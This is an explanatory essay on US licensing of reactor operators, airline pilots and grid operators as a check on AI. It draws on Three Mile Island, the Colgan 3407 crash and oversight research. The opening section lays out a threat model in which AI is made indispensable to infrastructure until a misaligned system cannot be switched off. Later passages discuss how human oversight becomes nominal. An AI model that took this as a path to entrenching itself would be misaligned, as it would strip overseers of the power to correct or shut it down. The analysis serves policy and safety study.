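# Licensed human operators in nuclear power, aviation and grid control as a check on AI

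## What operator licences are and why AI puts them in question

An operator licence is official permission for a named person to work the controls of a machine whose failure could kill people or cut off something they depend on. An authority grants it after an examination and can take it away. In the United States, reactor operators, airline pilots and high-voltage grid operators all hold one, though a pilot's is called a certificate and a grid operator's a credential. Automatic equipment already does much of the work in all three jobs, and companies and government agencies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). Does a law that requires a licensed person at the controls keep people in charge if AI comes to run the infrastructure?

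### The argument at stake

Part of the interest in this question comes from the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against human wishes. The version of that fear that concerns infrastructure involves no attack. Its steps are these:

1. AI does some task in a vital system better or more cheaply than people do, so the organisation in charge hands the task over.
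2. Staff lose practice or leave, and engineers design new equipment on the assumption that the AI will be there.
3. Turning the AI off now means losing the service, so the people with authority to turn it off are reluctant to use that authority.
4. An AI system in this position proves to be misaligned: it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. It already has the means to do harm, and people cannot take them back in time.

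*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt before AI becomes too powerful to control, makes this case at length. It supports the third step with an episode from 1931. When Thomas Edison died, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. People might put up with far more in the face of a recognised danger than they would for a ceremony, but the essay argues that too few of them would agree that the danger was real. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly forecasts a series of small, sensible-looking decisions that leaves essential infrastructure so dependent on AI that removing it would risk collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al.,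 2025) extends the worry to the economy, culture and the state.

Only the fourth step requires a powerful, misaligned AI. The first three could happen with software that works as intended, and those are the steps a licensing law might interrupt.

A common reply is that legal authority over critical systems stays with people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising, and they propose keeping AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Reactor control is one of their examples. Parts of it require superhuman speed, so engineers build narrow automatic tools for those parts, and people keep control of the whole. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports a similar view from a specialist named Zhao,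 who holds that the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a person must approve every action of an AI system, either the person will come to approve actions without checking them or a less safe rival will win. The MIRI essay describes such a rival in its example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm studies each recommendation, while the other follows them blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more money. A licensing law removes one way of winning this race, since no airline can undercut the others by flying without pilots while the law requires them. But the law does not stop a pilot or a grid operator from following an AI's recommendations as blindly as the second firm does.

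The law could also change. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a plan for AI in nuclear power that a US Department of Energy scientist presented at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025. One slide gave an aspiration of less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that this was part of "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". The aspiration doesn't change any rule, but it shows that some officials want to reduce the operator's share of the work.

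Some people argue that licensing keeps people in control, and others that it becomes a formality as machines take over the work. A third view is that safety should depend on the design of the plant or aircraft, so that nobody has to rely on the operator. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether operators can notice a fault in time, whether they can override the software, and whether the staffing rules will survive once the staff look unnecessary.

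### What a licence does

The simplest function of a licence is to bar people without one from working the controls. An employer who lets them do so breaks the law. This is easy to enforce, since an inspector need only compare the shift roster with the list of licence holders. Licence holders must also pass an examination, so they have shown some knowledge and skill to somebody other than their employer.

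A licence also makes a named person responsible. After an accident, investigators know who had charge of the controls. An operator who must answer for the result of an order also has grounds for refusing it that a manager would find hard to dismiss. The authority can withdraw the licence without proving a crime, and doing so may end the operator's career. Narayanan and Kapoor see the force of this threat in the self-driving car industry, where they believe the loss of its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo. Cruise's licence belonged to a company, but an operator licence puts the same kind of pressure on an individual, who has a livelihood to lose. A regulator can test software and order it out of service, but it can hold only the people and companies behind the software responsible.

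The three American regimes apply these functions to different jobs:

- **Reactors.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian reactors, licenses the people who operate them. With narrow exceptions, such as trainees under supervision, only they may manipulate the controls, meaning the apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die down).
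- **Airliners.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates. Every flight has a pilot in command, who is legally responsible for it and has final authority over it, and an airline must put at least two pilots on the flight deck.
- **The grid.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage network under federal supervision. Its standards require certified system operators, who have passed a NERC examination, at the desks from which companies direct the network in real time.

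All of these rules are about people. Other rules cover equipment design, but an operator licence does not itself limit how much of the work a machine may do while the licensed person sits beside it.

### What the machine is and how far it may act

"Automation" covers very different kinds of machinery. In fixed-rule automation, engineers specify in advance what the equipment will do. A protection system, for example, shuts down a reactor or disconnects a power line when a measurement crosses a set limit. It is fast and narrow, and engineers can test it against the limits they chose.

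A machine-learning aid uses patterns in data to give a person an answer, a forecast or a diagnosis. Argonne National Laboratory's fault-finding tool, described in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, is partly such an aid. Software called PRO-AID identifies a fault from plant data and physics-based models, and a language model then explains it in ordinary words to the operators, who still decide what to do. A layer of symbolic rules between the two restricts what the language model can produce, to prevent invented explanations.

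An AI agent receives a goal and access to tools, and it works through the steps without a person choosing each one. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), repeats experts' concern that unreliability is a bigger problem with agents because people have less control over them.

News about "AI in nuclear plants" often fails to distinguish office tools from systems that control a reactor. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors have had an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year, and most have accepted, according to *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The product is NIVA, an assistant that helps staff find what they need in technical, regulatory and operating records, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant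 for US nuclear fleet*. Southern Nuclear uses AI agents, but the example in Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) is a review of plant performance figures, which is office work. In a test at Purdue University, engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States according to Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026).

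How far a machine may act is a separate matter from what kind of machine it is. The classic scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table groups the scale's ten levels and applies them to an overloaded power line.

| Level | Division of work | The overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides; the computer at most carries out the order | The operator works out a remedy and enters it |
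| 2–4 | The computer lists options, suggests one or selects one; the person decides whether to act | The screen shows several remedies, perhaps with one marked as best |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The operator clicks "accept" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it | The remedy goes ahead unless the operator cancels it |
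| 7–9 | The computer acts and reports afterwards: always (7), if asked (8), or if it determines that a report is needed (9) | The operator reads about the remedy in a log, or never hears of it |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to act at all | The operator may not know that the line was overloaded |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for consent, because an operator's inattention holds an action up at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. A high level is not dangerous in itself. Engineers want a protection system to act without asking anyone because a person would be too slow, and its rule is narrow enough that they know beforehand what it will do. An agent at level 5 could be more worrying than a protection system if it sends the operator more proposals than anyone could read.

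For AI systems, the level depends largely on affordances and permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an affordance as a means of affecting the world, such as a data link to the circuit breakers, and a permission as authority to use it. It recommends granting only what the task requires, above all in critical infrastructure, where a malfunction can do severe damage and spread before anyone has time to respond. But it also forecasts that economic and strategic pressure will widen the permissions. The US Energy Department's grid programme already covers much of the scale. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the programme funds AI tools both to support operators in real time and to manage grid operations. A certified operator could be on duty with either kind of tool.

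### Effective and nominal control

Being present is not enough to put that operator in control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to do that. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A grid operator lacks it if the software closes a circuit breaker a second after the operator opens it. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option.

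*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would cause. If an AI aid advises a reactor operator to reduce power but does not display the readings behind the advice, the operator cannot tell a real fault from a broken sensor.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes a clear mind and sustained attention. An operator who has only a steady display to watch near the end of a long night shift may be unable to keep paying attention to it.

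*Fitting intentions* are the will to do the job properly. A grid operator whose bonus depends on keeping cheap power flowing may know the flow should be cut and still put it off.

These conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough varies with the job. A licence can help with some of them but not all. An examination helps with epistemic access because it tests what candidates know about the plant, but it does not test whether they will know what an AI system is doing at a given moment. Rules on health and rest help with self-control. The threat of losing the licence gives an operator a reason to be conscientious, but it can also have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must justify each override may let a bad output stand. No licence can provide causal power, which depends on how engineers have built the controls and which commands the software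 accepts.

On this account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. A licence can therefore make someone legally responsible who has too little power or knowledge to be morally responsible. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. Because the finding is about what people felt, it doesn't show how well a licensed professional would perform, but an operator who feels like a bystander has less reason to stay alert.

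A person has effective control if they understand the situation, can change the outcome, and are fit and willing to do so. Legal authority without those things is nominal control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that dependence on AI can weaken effective control while leaving legal authority in place. It adds that delegation alone is little evidence of this, since people may keep real decision rights and the means to replace the system. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* makes a similar distinction about property, between owning a machine on paper and having a device that can direct it or shut it down.

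Two grid control rooms where the same AI system recommends actions could both comply with a rule that requires a certified person at the desk, even if their operators use the AI very differently. In the first room, the operators run the network without the AI for a few shifts every month, and a switch on the desk cuts its link to the breakers. In the second, they have accepted every recommendation for two years, and only the vendor knows how to disconnect the system.

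## Reactor operators: what US law reserves to them

Congress wrote very little about the people who run reactors. Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, decide what qualifications they need, issue the licences and suspend them for violations. Elsewhere the Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls. Neither provision sets the size of a crew or requires anyone to be in the control room. NRC regulations set those requirements, and the commission can change them without Congress.

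### Who may touch the controls

Section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations' Part 50, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, sets the conditions that a company must meet to run one of the existing large reactors. Paragraph (i) reserves the controls to licensed operators and senior operators. Senior operators may also direct the work of other operators. The exceptions cover trainees, students and people handling fuel, all under supervision.

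Paragraph (j) covers equipment that is not a control but can still change the reactor's power, such as the turbine, which draws steam and so affects the temperature of the water going back to the reactor. An unlicensed person may work such equipment, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and paragraph (l) puts senior operators in charge of the others.

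Paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew for each shift. These are the numbers for some common layouts when every reactor on the site is running:

| Site | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 4 | 6 |

A single running reactor needs four licensed people on site. One senior operator must stay in the control room, and another licensed person must stay at the controls.

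In an emergency, paragraph (x) allows the company to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, which are the binding limits on how it runs the plant. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no obvious action within the rules would protect people as well. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. Software cannot give this approval, so situations that the rule-writers did not foresee still need a licensed person's judgement.

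Builders of new reactors can instead choose to follow Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It also reserves the controls to licensed people, but these may include generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), who are licensed as members of a class, without applying individually to the NRC. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors.

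### Getting and keeping a licence

At existing plants, every operator holds a specific licence, which the NRC issues to a named person after evaluating them. *Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the requirements. A technician who wants to join the control-room crew at a plant with one reactor must first complete her employer's training programme, which includes carrying out at least five significant manipulations that change the reactor's power or reactivity. She can do these at the plant or on a simulator that models its control room. A physician must also examine her, and her employer must certify that it needs another operator.

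The written examination samples from 14 subjects, from the physics of the chain reaction to emergency procedures. One subject is the design of the control and safety systems, including their automatic features and the ways they fail. The senior licence examination adds seven more subjects. The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and a session, normally on a simulator. Candidates have to recognise alarms, control the reactor in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a crew. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if she fails a second time, and after two years for each later failure.

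A reactor operator's employer may write, supervise and mark the written licensing exam, and may draft the operating test. The NRC must approve both in advance and can choose to prepare them itself.

Once she passes, her licence is valid only at that plant and lasts six years. To keep it active, she must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. If she falls short, she needs 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before she can resume her duties. She has a medical examination every two years and takes part in drug and alcohol testing.

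An operator must also complete continuous requalification programmes, each lasting up to two years, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The standard programme lists 27 exercises. She must practise some every year, including losses of coolant and power changes of 10% or more with the control rods in manual. She must practise others every two years, including a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), control rods that will not move, and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects reactivity. These exercises guard directly against skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice, because they make operators do by hand what machinery usually does. With the NRC's approval, a company may instead design its own programme based on a systematic analysis of the job.

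The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) dropped the rule that each operator must pass an NRC-run examination during the six-year licence term. Employers now normally do this testing, under programmes that the NRC reviews.

The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for a false statement in her application, a wilful breach of the rules, illegal drug use or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. The licence also expires if she leaves the company or if the company decides she no longer needs it. Federal law forbids companies to punish workers for raising safety concerns, but an operator who is thinking of shutting down a profitable reactor still knows that her employer, as well as the regulator, can end her licence.

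### What the machinery does by itself

Operators spend much of their shift watching automatic equipment work. Control systems keep water levels, pressures and temperatures close to values set by the crew or the plant's designers. The protection system automatically trips the reactor by inserting the control rods into the core. A related system starts the emergency cooling pumps.

A credited human action is one that a person must take for a plant's official safety analysis to hold. Because the crew needs time to work out what has happened, analysts commonly credit no such action in the first ten minutes or more of an accident. This makes the licensed operator a second line of defence in the fastest accidents.

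Paragraph (i) does not forbid any of this, because it restricts unlicensed people, not control circuits. But the rules do restrict automatic load following, in which a plant's output rises and falls with electricity demand in response to outside signals.

A grid company can adjust a gas-fired power station in this way every few seconds. At a reactor, the same signal would change the nuclear reaction. In the most common American design, opening the turbine's steam valves further sends cooler water back to the reactor. Cooler water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, so the chain reaction speeds up. Paragraph (j) therefore covers the turbine, and a licensed operator must know of the change and consent to it. An automatic signal would adjust the turbine without that consent. If the signal moved the control rods directly, a grid dispatcher with no reactor licence would in effect be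 manipulating the controls, which paragraph (i) prohibits.

Operators may still adjust a reactor's power by hand to follow demand. At the Columbia plant in Washington State, they lower power when the regional power agency asks, often in spring when the dams have plenty of water. French reactors respond to automatic signals, so the US ban on this is a choice about authority rather than a physical necessity.

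In practice, a machine at an existing US reactor may hold the power level a licensed person has chosen or shut the reactor down, but it may not choose a new level on an outsider's instructions. An AI agent that raised and lowered power to earn more in the electricity market would probably meet the same objection as the dispatcher's signal. Software that recommended each change to the operator would avoid that objection, and paragraph (j) sets no standard for how carefully the operator must think before consenting.

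### Three Mile Island

Licensed operators have also overruled automatic equipment that was responding correctly. The best-known case is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that regulates this pressure, and within seconds the protection system shut the reactor down. The valve should have closed when the pressure then dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

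The control panel light for this valve went out when the valve received the electrical command to close, whether or not it had moved, and the operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators were used to high readings there. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were behind the main panels. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell far behind.

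About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps that force water into the reactor's cooling system. The reactor needed that water. But the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser climbing, and they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill. A full pressuriser has no cushion of steam, so a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from the pressuriser, as they had learned to do, and concluded that the system had too much water.

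In fact the system was losing water through the open valve. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser. Within a few minutes of the emergency pumps starting, the operators shut one down and sharply reduced the flow from another. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was passing through them, and the operators turned those off too. The top of the core was soon above the water.

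A newly arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve in the same line. By then the fuel was severely damaged, and about half the core eventually melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than that of a chest X-ray.

All four men on shift in the control room at Three Mile Island had licences. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. Yet their training had paid too little attention to serious accidents. They had practised on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, so they had never seen the combination that misled them. Operators at the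 Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had seen it in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open, and they too had cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the warning did not reach the Three Mile Island crew.

The NRC responded by raising the pass mark for its examinations and adding questions on heat transfer and fluid behaviour. A 1982 law required it to write rules on simulator training, and an NRC rule that took effect in May 1987 revised the examinations and required a simulation facility. The minimum crew requirement in paragraph (m), which companies had to meet by January 1984, was part of the same reforms. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect training and share lessons from accidents.

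In control rooms, companies also installed indicators of a relief valve's true position, instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling, and a single display of the most important safety readings. Under new emergency procedures, operators responded to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first having to diagnose the cause.

People who want better operators and people who want to rely on them less can both cite this accident. The Kemeny commission concluded that it would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, which suggests putting such decisions out of an operator's reach. But people, not the automatic equipment, detected the stuck valve and isolated it. The crew at Davis-Besse isolated a stuck valve in under half an hour, so better information and training could plausibly have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island as well. The operators at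 Three Mile Island had the power to override the machinery but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and their examinations had not revealed the gap.

### Twelve reactors and one control room

The company NuScale Power drew on the second lesson, less reliance on operators, to argue for smaller crews. Its original design had up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. Paragraph (m) sets no crew size for such a plant, because it covers at most three reactors and assumes that three reactors have at least two control rooms. NuScale therefore had to justify its own crew size.

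NuScale argued in part that its safety analysis did not rely on human action in any of the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand. It also ran crews through demanding scenarios in a control room simulator to test whether they could handle the workload. In its 2020 review of the design, the NRC accepted a minimum of six licensed people for all 12 reactors. In 2021 it approved a later plan with three.

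A conventional plant needs four licensed people to run one reactor, while NuScale's plan has one for every four reactors. The crew can be smaller because the reactors are designed to cool themselves, and no AI system does the missing operators' work. No NuScale plant has yet run in the United States, so the evidence that three people are enough comes from analysis and simulation. The approval shows that the NRC will treat crew size as a technical question and will accept a much smaller crew if the operators have less to do.

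### AI in existing control rooms

As of mid-2026, neither section 50.54 nor Part 55 mentioned AI. In its 2023 AI strategy, the NRC distinguishes levels of autonomy, from software that gives people insights to machines that make decisions without human intervention, and anticipates closer scrutiny as autonomy increases. The strategy is a planning document and sets no limit on what AI may do in a control room.

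For now, a company that wanted AI to help control a large reactor would have to satisfy the general rules on plant equipment. Under Section 50.59, a company needs the NRC's prior approval to alter its plant if, for instance, the new equipment could malfunction with a result that the safety analysis has not considered. A company would find it hard to rule this out for a controller built on machine learning, because the designers cannot list in advance everything it might do. An AI office assistant that searches maintenance records does not raise this problem.

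The NRC wants companies to make more use of section 50.59 for conventional software. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance from November on the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency equipment. Companies had read earlier guidance as ruling out digital replacements for these systems without prior approval. The NRC says that wording "gave a mistaken impression", and the draft removes it. The draft covers digital equipment, not AI, and also addresses software common cause failure, in which a single error disables several backup channels at once. But it would encourage companies to make more of the initial judgements about their most important automatic systems.

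Operator licensing is also under revision. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. gHale reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) that one of the resulting proposals, which applies to both existing and new plants, would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible and change the requirements for earthquake design, reporting and decommissioning. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

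## Airline pilots: certificates, final authority and the minimum crew

For reactors, one section of the federal code reserves the controls for licensed operators, sets the chain of command and fixes the size of the crew. For airliners, separate regulations cover a pilot's certificate, a captain's authority and the number of pilots, although people often speak of "the two-pilot rule" as if it were a single protection. The government could change any one of these regulations and leave the others alone.

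### Three rules that can change separately

Part 61 of the FAA's regulations sets out the requirements for a pilot certificate. For airlines, section 121.545 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone from manipulating the controls in flight except the airline's own qualified pilots and a few other authorised pilots. Like the equivalent rule for reactors, this applies only to people, so it does not restrict autopilots.

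The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives final authority to the pilot in command, who on an airliner is normally the captain. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. She needs nobody's approval to do so, whereas a nuclear company needs a senior operator's approval before it departs from its licence conditions. An airline captain who uses this power must send a written report within ten days of returning to base. The Code of Federal Regulations also gives her full control over the other crew members "without limitation", but it does not explicitly extend that control to software.

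Two regulations set the minimum number of pilots. Under section 25.1523, the FAA approves a minimum crew for each type of large aircraft. FAA guidance on that section starts with each crew member's workload, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 25* reproduces the list of work to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. Section 121.385 requires at least two pilots on every airline flight, whatever crew size the aircraft was designed for.

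These rules have sometimes changed one at a time. Congress raised the certificate requirement for first officers, the second pilots on airliners, without changing the captain's authority or the size of the crew. Airlines had earlier dropped the flight engineer as the FAA approved aircraft designed for two, and the captain's authority stayed the same. If a manufacturer won approval for an airliner that one person could fly, airlines would still have to put two pilots aboard until the FAA amended section 121.385. An amendment to section 91.3 would be harder for the public to notice, because it could let software refuse certain orders from the captain while two certificated pilots still sat in their usual seats.

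The rules for small charter aircraft are already looser. The eCFR's *§ 135.99 Composition of flight crew* requires a second pilot if the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats. Smaller charter aircraft normally need one too when they carry passengers and fly by instruments rather than by the view outside, but section 135.105 lets the FAA authorise an approved autopilot in place of the second pilot.

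### Earning and keeping the certificate

Both pilots on an airliner must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade. The usual minimum age is 23, according to the eCFR's *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements*. Angle of Attack's *§ 61.159 — Aeronautical Experience* puts the required experience at 1,500 hours, including 500 of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 50 in the relevant class of aircraft. Many candidates build these hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft. All candidates must also take a course that includes simulator training, and pass a written examination and a flight test.

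Former military pilots can qualify with 750 flight hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree programs with 1,000. They may start at 21, but their certificates carry a restriction on serving as pilot in command (reproduced by J. J. Keller). In practice, they can work as first officers but not as captains.

A pilot also needs a type rating for the model she flies. To become a captain, she generally needs 1,000 hours of airline flying or certain comparable work. A new jet pilot flies her first 25 hours of real flights under a check pilot, an experienced pilot whom the FAA has approved to test others. An airline normally may not pair two pilots who both have fewer than 75 hours of airline flying in the type they are flying.

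After that, the standard rules require the following:

| Requirement | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical examination | Every 12 months; every 6 from age 40 | Usually every 12 months |
| Simulator checks and training | A proficiency check every 12 months, and a check or approved simulator course every 6 | A proficiency check or simulated airline flight every 24 months, and a check or simulator course every 12 |
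| Check on a real route | Every 12 months | None |
| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | The same |

A proficiency check includes emergencies too dangerous to stage in the air, and pilots can do nearly all of it in a simulator, along with the three takeoffs and landings. Many large airlines instead follow an FAA-approved programme that they build around an analysis of the job. The check pilot usually works for the same airline as the pilot being tested, so employers do much of the routine testing, as they do at nuclear plants.

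The certificate has no expiry date, although an airline cannot legally use a pilot who has turned 65. It stays with the pilot when she changes jobs, while a reactor operator's licence ends when the operator leaves the company. An airline can dismiss a captain who refuses to fly, but only the FAA can take away her certificate, and she can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A pilot therefore has somewhat more protection against her employer than a reactor operator has.

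### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

Until 2013, a first officer could join a US airline with a commercial pilot certificate, which takes about 250 hours of flying. Congress raised the requirement, generally to 1,500 hours, because of a crash in which both pilots already had well over that number.

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. During the climb, the captain had set a switch for icing conditions that made the stall warning come on at a higher speed. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. But the crew then planned their approach at a speed suited to ice-free conditions. As the aircraft slowed, neither pilot reacted to the low-speed cue, which the NTSB describes as a red and black bar beside the airspeed scale.

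The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, then came on, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying faster than its stall speed. The captain should have pushed the column forward, but he pulled it back, and the wing stalled. A second device, the stick pusher, pushed the column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against that too. All 49 people on board died, as did a man in the house the aircraft hit.

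The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause. It also blamed the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed, their off-topic conversation when the rules forbade it, the captain's poor management of the flight and the airline's procedures for choosing speeds. It did not list a shortage of flying hours. The captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer had 2,244, the latter according to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*. The first finding in the FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) is that the crew was properly certificated and qualified. Yet the captain had failed several flight tests before passing them, and he had not seen the stick pusher operate in simulator training.

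The victims' families campaigned for stricter standards. The FAA (2010) asked the public whether ground training could replace some flying experience, and 1,299 commenters responded. That summer, Congress required every airline pilot to hold the higher certificate with at least 1,500 flight hours. The law let the FAA credit academic courses towards the total if they would improve safety more than the missing hours would, according to the agency's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). The reduced totals for military pilots and graduates come from that provision.

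Pilots' unions defend the rule by pointing out that no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person between the Colgan crash and January 2025. But other changes could also help explain that record. Airlines must now use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls, and must track pilots who repeatedly fail checks. Both measures address what went wrong in the Colgan crash more directly than extra flight hours do.

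Regional airlines and some flight schools object that hours measure exposure rather than competence. A thousand hours in a small aircraft in good weather may teach little about handling an airliner in ice. The Pilot Source Studies compared new hires at regional airlines and found that those who joined after the rule took effect needed more extra training than earlier hires. This counts against a simple link between hours and competence, but the studies measured success in training, not accidents, and airlines may have had a weaker pool of applicants by then.

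Flight-hour requirements appeal to legislators largely because inspectors can easily verify a pilot's total. But an hour with the autopilot on counts the same as an hour of flying by hand.

### One flight, from gate to gate

Before an Airbus A320 flies from Chicago to Denver, a dispatcher on the ground plans the route and fuel, and the captain must agree to the plan. The dispatcher, like the pilots, holds an FAA certificate. The pilots load the route into the flight management system, a computer that works out the path, speeds and fuel use for the whole trip. One of them taxis the aircraft to the runway by hand.

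The pilot flying, who may be the captain or the first officer, takes off by hand while the other pilot watches the instruments and calls out speeds. The pilot flying usually switches on the autopilot in the first few minutes of the climb. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the heading, height or path it is given, and a linked system adjusts the engines. The autopilot can take its targets from the flight management system or from dials that the pilots turn. When a controller tells the crew to turn left, a pilot dials in the new heading and the autopilot makes the turn.

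The software flies the aircraft for nearly two hours of cruise. The pilots talk to controllers, check the fuel and the weather ahead, and ask for a different route if they need one. Section 121.544 requires the pilot who is not flying to monitor, but leaves the details to the airline's manual.

The autopilot follows the planned descent and then a radio beam towards the runway. The pilots still decide when to slow down and when to lower the flaps and landing gear. In reasonable weather, the pilot flying turns the autopilot off late in the approach and lands by hand. In thick fog, the autopilot can land the aircraft, but only on a suitably equipped runway and after the crew has set up the approach.

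In a survey that John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight, and Airbus pilots said about half that. These are pilots' own estimates and are now more than a decade old. Still, at seven minutes a flight, a pilot could meet the 90-day experience rule with about 20 minutes of hand-flying, or with none outside a simulator.

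Most of this automation follows the pilots' instructions. The pilots choose the destination and the targets, and they can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the controls. A design rule, section 25.1329, requires this button to be within reach of each pilot. The A320 also has software that stays on while the pilots fly by hand.

### Software that limits the pilot

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the wings and tail. In an A320, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers work out how to move the control surfaces. This made flight-envelope protection possible: the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. With everything working, an A320 will not bank more steeply than 67 degrees, even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully over. If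 the pilot pulls it all the way back, the nose rises only to the steepest angle the wing can sustain.

The Boeing 777's computers resist a command that would exceed the limits, but a pilot can override them by pulling or pushing hard enough. Compared with the Airbus design, this gives pilots more room to act when the computer is wrong but less protection against their own mistakes.

Colgan 3407 is strong evidence for firm limits on what a pilot can make an aircraft do. The stick pusher was a crude form of envelope protection, and the captain overpowered it. With Airbus-style protection, the same pull would probably not have stalled the aircraft. The operators at Three Mile Island made a comparable mistake with the emergency cooling.

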